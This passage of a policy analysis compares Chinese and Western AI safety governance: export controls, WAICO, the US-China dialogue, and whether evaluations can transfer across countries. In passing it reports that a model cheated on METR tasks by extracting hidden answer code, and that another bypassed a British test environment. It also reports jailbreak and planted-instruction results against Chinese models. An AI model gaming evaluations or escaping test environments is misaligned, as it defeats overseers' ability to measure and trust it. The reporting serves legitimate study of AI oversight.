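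Fear of misuse explains the large-model entry poorly. If the ministries mainly feared misuse, they would be strictest about open release, which gives the weights to everyone permanently, but the draft makes open release easier than a sale to one known customer. The draft's three tests also don't measure danger. A model could need a licence because it is popular, cheap to train, or among the world's safest. None of the AI entries that Akin describes tests whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

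The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That suits controls meant to protect a commercial advantage, which disappears when competitors catch up, but a model that can help make a weapon stays dangerous after better ones appear. The ministry promises to make exports easier for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. That makes sense if China wants to reward partners, but membership is weak evidence that a recipient will keep a model safe.

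Independent analysts mostly emphasise industry and leverage over other countries. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing, and sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. It also links the registration rule on foreign owners to Manus, the agent developer whose sale to a foreign buyer Beijing reversed. Under the new rules, a similar deal could need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad.

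The Straits Times reports that Beijing had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told the newspaper that the 2026 draft was "more than routine maintenance" and targeted industries where China's advantage was growing. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, saw the draft as a response to Western demands for control over key technologies, according to KSL.

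The industrial explanation is compatible with support for open release, although a country guarding an asset would not normally help companies give it away. Open release has helped Chinese developers win users and a reputation abroad. They can still earn money by hosting the models, and they usually keep their training data and code private. A policy that encourages free downloads while controlling ownership, training methods and private licences therefore makes commercial sense.

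Chinese leaders may not separate the two motives as sharply as foreign analysts do. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property affects national security. Even so, the draft shows convergence with Western safety policy mainly on cyberattacks. It would show much more convergence if the ministries refused an open model an automatic licence because the model had failed a dangerous-capability evaluation. The licensing procedure could allow that, but the ministries have not said they will use it that way.

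### How chip controls became a safety issue

In Framework 3.0, TC260 says that "certain countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. It lists this among the inherent risks of AI infrastructure, alongside backdoors in chips and faults in software components.

The placement follows from the broad meaning of anquan, which includes a secure supply. A hospital system could fail because of a faulty chip or because its supplier stopped providing updates, and patients would suffer either way. China Trade News (2026) warned Chinese companies in February that American regulators were extending controls from physical goods to remote access to technology, which could interrupt services and contracts. The June restriction on Anthropic's models was an example of such a control.

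TC260's account of the export controls also has a political purpose. It describes them as malicious and ignores the reasons other governments give for them. A month later, China proposed controls that could create the same risk for foreign companies that rely on Chinese technology. The Ministry of Commerce would answer that its list is narrow and leaves most AI exports unrestricted. American officials also defend their controls as necessary for national security.

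The two governments therefore disagree about whether chip controls reduce AI risk or add to it. Washington restricts sales of the best chips partly to stop a rival from gaining dangerous capabilities. TC260's list gives Chinese negotiators a reason to bring up those restrictions in talks about AI safety. American negotiators would probably treat a request to relax them as a demand for a trade concession, which could make it harder to agree on anything else. United Daily News' *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* already presents the October draft as a counterattack against the chip controls.

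The chip controls have also encouraged China to depend less on American suppliers. Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to AFP's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. If other developers do the same, the United States will have less influence over Chinese training. The October draft would restrict exports of the methods that make such large clusters work, which American controls gave China a reason to develop.

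A separate dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can help a company short of chips catch up. American officials accused Moonshot of using it on American models to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions. According to CSET's summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), China rejected the accusation and said the practice was common in both countries.

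Chip scarcity also affects which models safety laws cover. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers often save computing power with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of a very large model for each task. Such a model can be more capable than one would expect from the number of operations used to train it. Kimi K3 meets the parameter test in China's draft but probably falls below the thresholds in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. US limits on Chinese access to chips may therefore help keep some of China's strongest models outside those state laws.

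## The international bodies China joins, founds or stays outside

China takes part in most of the international bodies that discuss AI safety, and in July 2026 it founded another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China remains outside the network of government institutes that test advanced models together. Chinese officials therefore help write statements about shared risks but have little part in working out how to measure them. None of these bodies can order a developer to test or withhold a model, so joining one is weaker evidence of convergence than a change in China's own standards.

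| Body or process | China | United States | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | State shared concerns |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | State shared concerns |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | State shared concerns |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | State shared concerns |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Supports a central UN role | Voted against appointing the panel's members | Review evidence; bring governments together |
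| Evaluation network | Not a member | Founding member | Run joint tests and compare methods |
| Singapore Consensus | Scientists and company staff contributed | Scientists and company staff contributed | Recommend research |
| WAICO | Founder and host | Not a member | Training and practical cooperation |
| US-China dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | Exchange testing practices and warnings |

### The summit statements

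At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China and the United States signed a declaration that, as MIRI quotes it, called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement that discussed thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign it, although Beijing-based Zhipu AI joined the separate company commitments. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

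China and the United States have therefore each missed one of the four. The new American administration refused to join in Paris because it opposed what it saw as excessive regulation. China's reasons for staying out in Seoul are less clear.

The subject of the statements also changed. The Bletchley text focused on severe risks from frontier models, while the Paris and New Delhi texts gave more space to access, growth and development. A government could sign the later texts without having a view on deceptive models or biological weapons. China's signatures fit Sheehan's point that its officials worry about exclusion, but they are poor evidence that its policy on the most severe risks has changed.

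### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Chinese government says that all countries should write AI rules together, and the UN's AI bodies come closest to that model. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) traces them to General Assembly resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

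The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It reviews research and cannot tell governments what to do. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint its members and the United States voted against. China's position on the panel is closer to that of most governments than the United States' position is.

The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. It is open to every UN member but cannot make binding rules. Like the panel, it covers only non-military AI.

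Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, attended UN meetings and policy discussions in Geneva that month. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), she highlights the panel's warning about an "AI divide" between countries that can shape the technology and countries that cannot. She also argues, as a European or Singaporean official might, that governments need more interoperability, because separate rules would give companies conflicting standards and duplicated work.

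Her priorities differ more. She lists export controls on advanced chips among the barriers that divide countries, and says that using AI in health, education and farming is often a more immediate concern for much of the Global South than debates about frontier models. If most UN members agree with her, the Global Dialogue will probably spend more time on access to AI than on tests for deception or loss of control.

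### Outside the evaluation network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. There is no public evidence that they invited China or that China asked to join.

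By staying outside the network, China misses the practical work of testing models together, though it loses no legal right, because the network cannot approve a model or issue a certificate. When members test the same model and get different results, their staff can find out whether the cause was the language, the tools or the scoring. Chinese testers have to learn such things from published reports or by themselves, and they have no say in which methods become common practice. The members also miss the expertise of Chinese institutes, which probably know the most about how Chinese models behave in Chinese.

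If China were invited, deciding which Chinese body should accept would be awkward. The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety & Development Association (CnAISDA), which MIRI calls "China's own AI safety institute".

That description is too generous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from a New York policy organisation, explains that CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and not a government agency. Its members include:

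- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute
- CCID, another think tank linked to that ministry

CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do, and there is no public evidence that it has a legal mandate or a permanent testing staff. The lack of legal power is not unusual, since its American counterpart also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, but the lack of its own testers matters more. According to Asia Society, CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese developers, but it does not work as closely with them as American government testers do with American companies.

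The group's membership could also cause diplomatic trouble. In 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. An American official might hesitate to share testing methods with a group that includes the academy.

CnAISDA gives foreigners someone to talk to, but a Chinese company can launch a model without the association ever examining it.

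### The scientists' channels

Chinese and Western scientists have gone further than their governments in describing what AI systems should never do. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began at Ditchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement set five "red lines": AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their creators.

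The TC260 Framework now covers some version of all five. This fits Sheehan's account of how scientists' concerns reach Chinese officials, though the incidents of 2026 may explain it as well.

A newer channel runs through Singapore. The organisers of a conference held there on 18 and 19 May published the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) about two months later. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, has close ties to China.

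The other contributors include staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei and CAICT. They also include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office, and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. Chinese experts can therefore meet some of the evaluation network's members without belonging to the network. Nobody on the list is from an American government agency, which fits Asia Society's complaint that American officials have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

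The contributors agreed on fairly specific research priorities. They want evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They also want testers to retrain open-weight models for harmful purposes before release, to see what the models can then do. That would address the main danger of open release. An Alibaba employee was among the contributors, but the company had reported no weapons-related tests of any kind for Qwen 3.5.

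The gap is possible because contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the document calls itself a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

Experts in a Chinese-led project have reached similar conclusions. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report says that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. This is close to the logic of a Western frontier safety framework. The contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but they did not commit their companies or the Chinese government to these practices either.

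### What WAICO is

China first proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Premier Li Qiang warned delegates about an AI "monopoly". The plan did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

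The list below comes from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Supercar Blondie is an unusual source for a treaty, but its list matches the regional totals in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report. Fudan University (2026) records the seven later signatures.

| Group | Countries |
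|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Signed on 31 July | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

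By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry briefing that Mchunu (2026) relays in the blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*. China's legislature had just ratified the agreement. The ministry's spokesman said that China was taking the lead in doing so, which suggests that most other members had not yet ratified it.

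The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no governing council, voting rules or budget, and no power to test models, set binding standards or investigate incidents. In November the foreign ministry said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and building the abilities of countries in the Global South.

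Xi's speech at the conference on 17 July was more specific about safety than WAICO's published aims. According to MIRI, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 used almost the same list in Framework 3.0's principle on loss of control. The framework's wording therefore reflects the leadership's position as well as the views of TC260's experts, which makes other parts of the government more likely to take it seriously. But there is no public sign that WAICO will run any of the systems Xi described.

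### A rival body or a missing one

The membership list supports the view that WAICO fills a gap. None of the founders belongs to the G7 or the EU, and only Kenya was also a founding member of the evaluation network. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Countries such as Laos and Zambia had no place in the evaluation network to give up by joining WAICO.

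This argument is weaker for the larger members. Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa already belong to the G20, and any of them can speak at the UN. WAICO also lacks some countries that one would expect to join a body for states outside the Western alliances. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, did not sign on either date in July, and neither did Singapore, which has become a meeting place for Chinese and Western safety researchers.

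Outlook Business describes WAICO as a Chinese attempt to challenge American influence over AI rules. China has promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among members, which could help make membership attractive.

A Kenyan regulator might want to check an open-weight Chinese model before hospitals use it. The evaluation network could help her learn how to test the model, and WAICO could help her get training, computing power or advice from the developer. Kenya can accept both kinds of help. The two bodies would start to compete if WAICO also gave her a Chinese test such as GB/T 45654, which does not measure whether a model helps with weapons, and encouraged her to treat a pass as sufficient.

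For now, WAICO fills a gap more than it competes with the evaluation network. Its work overlaps more with that of the UN, whose General Assembly has also adopted a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. This is a little awkward for Beijing, which calls the UN the main channel for AI governance but has based its own organisation in Shanghai.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

China and the United States had tried a government dialogue on AI before 2026. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because they were staffed by diplomats and White House officials whose institutions had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them.

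Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to restart their countries' dialogue on AI governance. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs could misuse AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

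Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round of the China-US dialogue on AI, held during trade talks in the United States in September. China's commerce ministry said the round came under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 25 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

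Because the AI talks are linked to trade, they have powerful sponsors but are also exposed to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that their approaches would "not always converge".

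According to Bessent, the main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (remarks to CNBC, carried by AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same answer, he described a narrower limit, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human involvement would violate the broader version, but perhaps not the narrower one.

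Either version would go further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and would address a subject that the UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the EU AI Act all leave out. But it is unclear what counts as human involvement or how either side could check compliance. The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

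The AsiaOne report of Bessent's interview mentions no agreement on exchanging test methods. The two governments may have left that for the second round of their dialogue, which, according to United Daily News, they scheduled for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In Shenzhen, Trump restated the limits of American cooperation, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That position is compatible with a bilateral deal but probably not with the UN framework that Beijing says it wants.

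### Who could carry out an agreement

Asia Society argues that the dialogue faces a practical problem as well as mistrust. Neither government has an agency that can test advanced models, decide how much risk is too much and ensure that action follows. Authority rests mostly with people who cannot evaluate the models, rather than with those who understand them, which Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

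| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Stopping a release | No agency with general authority | CAC, for services offered to the public |
| Judging threats to national security | National Security Agency and others | State security and public security ministries |
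| Leading the bilateral talks | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng |

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their systems, but only voluntarily. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

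An executive order that month created a voluntary process in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The process mostly concerns cyberattacks. Its threshold for a dangerous model is secret, so a Chinese official could not compare it with a Chinese threshold even if one existed.

China's foreign ministry can negotiate about AI, but it has neither the expertise nor the rank to direct the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry or the army. The Asia Society thinks Beijing still lacks an official body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

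The two problems differ somewhat, though. CAC can already keep a public service off the market, so China mainly lacks an official tester whose results CAC would use. The United States has better testers but would probably need a new law to give them similar power. Its June restriction on two Anthropic models shows that it can act quickly through export controls, but these are a crude substitute for a regular review.

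The briefing acknowledges that rivalry and mistrust remain fundamental. Its more modest claim, that agreements between leaders fail without agencies to carry them out, fits the history of the Geneva talks. It may also help explain why the Shenzhen meeting produced a principle about war. Two presidents can announce that humans will make military decisions without first agreeing on how to measure a model's abilities, but they would need that agreement to exchange useful test results.

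Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subjects to begin with, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants other states or terrorists to gain such weapons. The US Energy Department already has relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Cyberattacks are a harder subject, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and might reveal its own methods by discussing how it tests for them.

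Access to the models is likely to be a problem whatever the subject. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system properly without access to it, and Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for sensitive technology. Each side could instead test its own models and share the methods and results, but the tests would have to be similar enough for the other side to interpret the results.

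## Whether a safety test done in one country can count in another

If Washington and Beijing each test their own models and exchange the results, officials on both sides will have to decide how much to rely on the other's results. For now, a foreign result could inform their decisions but not replace a test of their own. The reasons are partly political, but there is also a technical problem. Testers make many small choices when they run an evaluation, and a single choice can change the result more than twentyfold. The two countries have no agreed way of making or reporting those choices.

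### Four degrees of interoperability

Interoperability means that one country can use another's test results or reports without the two having identical rules. It can be limited or extensive.

A shared vocabulary at least lets officials read each other's reports, provided that words such as "red-teaming" mean the same to both. Shared test methods let laboratories in two countries run the same kind of test in the same way, so their scores can be compared. When governments exchange results, each decides how much weight to give the other's findings. Mutual recognition goes furthest, because a government formally agrees to accept another country's test or certificate and gives up the right to demand its own.

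| Degree | What a regulator can do | Among members of the evaluation network | Between China and those members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Understand a foreign report | Glossary in a 2026 guide | Many shared names for risks, with different meanings |
| Shared test methods | Compare foreign scores with its own | Guide for automated tests; agents still to come | No agreed method |
| Exchanged results | Treat foreign findings as evidence | Joint tests | Mostly published reports |
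| Mutual recognition | Skip its own test | None | None |

Regulators could get much of the practical benefit of mutual recognition without a treaty if laboratories documented their tests well. For example, a laboratory in Shanghai could test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and send the EU's AI Office its methods and full records. The AI Office could repeat a tenth of the tasks and, if the scores agreed, spend the time it saved on another risk.

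### What has to come with a score

Before relying on a foreign result, a regulator would need to know six things:

- which version of the model the testers used
- how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, which specialists call elicitation
- what tools and computing budget they gave it
- how they scored the answers
- how large the statistical uncertainty is
- who ran the test, and whether anyone else could block its publication

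The version tested matters because companies often run several forms of a model under one name. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's testing centre, downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression and CAISI's own settings had not distorted the results.

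The same assessment shows how elicitation can affect results. Z.ai recommends a short instruction for mathematics questions, which tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI found that test scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without this instruction. A tester who did not know about it would therefore have underestimated the same model.

Tools and token limits (caps on how many short pieces of text a model may use) have similar effects. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a common programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are differences in instructions, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and the token limit.

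The scoring rule can matter more than any of these. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

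| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol under the other two rules but not under the standard one. The middle estimate is also extremely uncertain, since 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

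METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. It relied mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A foreign official who received only the 11.3-hour figure would not know any of this.

It is also unclear how independent the test was. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. A regulator in Beijing would have more reason to worry about such a veto than one in Washington.

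### What the evaluation network has agreed

The evaluation network (NAAIMES) has done the most to solve these problems, but only among its members, which do not include China.

The network has run joint tests to find out whether its institutes can measure the same thing. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes one led by Britain, Singapore and Japan that other members joined. The institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks, to build shared methods for different subjects.

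Members then met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and say whether they want a model's best performance or its usual performance. They should publish enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and state the uncertainty. They should also check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, which is one way to catch the cheating that METR found. Finally, they should pay attention to different languages and cultures, and present headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

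Members agreed on how to test, but not on which results should stop a release. They also left five questions open, including what evaluators should keep secret and how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone. CAISI (2026) called the consensus "preliminary".

In July 2026 the network turned the consensus into its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says evaluators should always mark every model's answers the same way. They may vary the instructions and settings if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a poor instruction for one model would make the comparison unfair. The guide also says they should record each change and check automatic marking against human judgement on a sample.

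The guide could also help companies comply with European law. The EU Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test, and a company that followed the guide would have some of the evidence that its evaluations meet those requirements.

But the network's guide leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and trials of whether a model helps people do something harmful. Those exclusions cover most of what matters between China and the network's members. China's filing tests, under GB/T 45654-2025, count forbidden answers and refusals, so a Chinese developer could not use the guide to make its filing scores comparable with foreign ones. The excluded trials are also among the best ways to learn whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

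The method also has a strong American influence. The network based the guide largely on draft practices from NIST, the American standards institute to which CAISI belongs. CAISI also promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. This influence could make Chinese officials reluctant to adopt the advice as written, though it does not make the advice worse.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

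The United States and Britain can test Chinese open-weight models without China's permission. They have published several assessments, which together are the best available evidence of how well one country can measure another's AI.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came first, in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When it used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

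That December, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, and GPT-5 scored 65.6 per cent.

By May 2026 CAISI was also examining the gap between a developer's own results and an outsider's. DeepSeek's figures suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. Some of its scores were:

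| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 32%, estimated from part of the test | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% | 79% |
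| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek did relatively badly on the two tests with hidden questions, possibly because its training data included questions from the public tests. But it also did badly on the public cybersecurity test, so this cannot be the whole explanation. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

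CAISI combined these different tests using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are roughly 12 times higher. If DeepSeek solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

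The British estimate of the gap is smaller. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the network attack. The testers think they slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because they did not tune their methods for those models.

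The two governments' figures conflict less than they seem to. CAISI's eight months is an average over five fields, including mathematics and science, while the British figure covers only cyber abilities. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. When the Americans and the British measured nearly the same thing with different sets of tasks, both found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, though GLM-5.2 did worse on the British network. Exchanging results like these is useful because a second laboratory can confirm the main finding and show where it might not hold.

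*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) went further, because the two institutes tested one model together. They published their results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and before the company released the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, which used 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

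Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can carry out the attack, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders. Test environments are imperfect too, and researchers said that Kimi K3 later bypassed one at the British institute, according to The Standard.

Even the same tester can report different scores for the same model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave the model 21.4 per cent on the browser test, with a margin of 0.9, while the joint assessment later that month gave it 24 per cent. The difference is small and changes no conclusion, but a regulator with a threshold of 23 per cent would need to know which score to use.

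### What China could object to

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objects to "politicizing and instrumentalising technology", a general complaint about how the United States treats Chinese AI companies. The ministry was answering a question about threatened sanctions over distillation, not about safety tests, but the complaint would apply at least to how Washington presented the first DeepSeek report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved American dominance.

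CAISI also tests whether models repeat Communist Party narratives. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. China's filing tests push developers in the opposite direction, so the same answer on Taiwan could help a model pass in Beijing and count against it in Washington. Better testing methods would not enable the two governments to accept each other's results on this subject.

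A fairer technical objection is that CAISI's comparison of safeguards was partly between a model and a complete product. CAISI ran the bare weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it tested American models as the public gets them, with their developers' extra filters switched on. It accepts that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service might have produced different results.

CAISI's approach still makes sense for judging misuse, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without Z.ai's filters. It would be a poor guide to the safety of Z.ai's own chatbot. The report describes the set-up clearly enough that a Chinese official could accept the test as evidence about misuse but not about the chatbot.

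Some of the findings are favourable to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attempt to hijack it as an agent. The later reports also read more like technical documents than the 2025 press release does.

### What China tests
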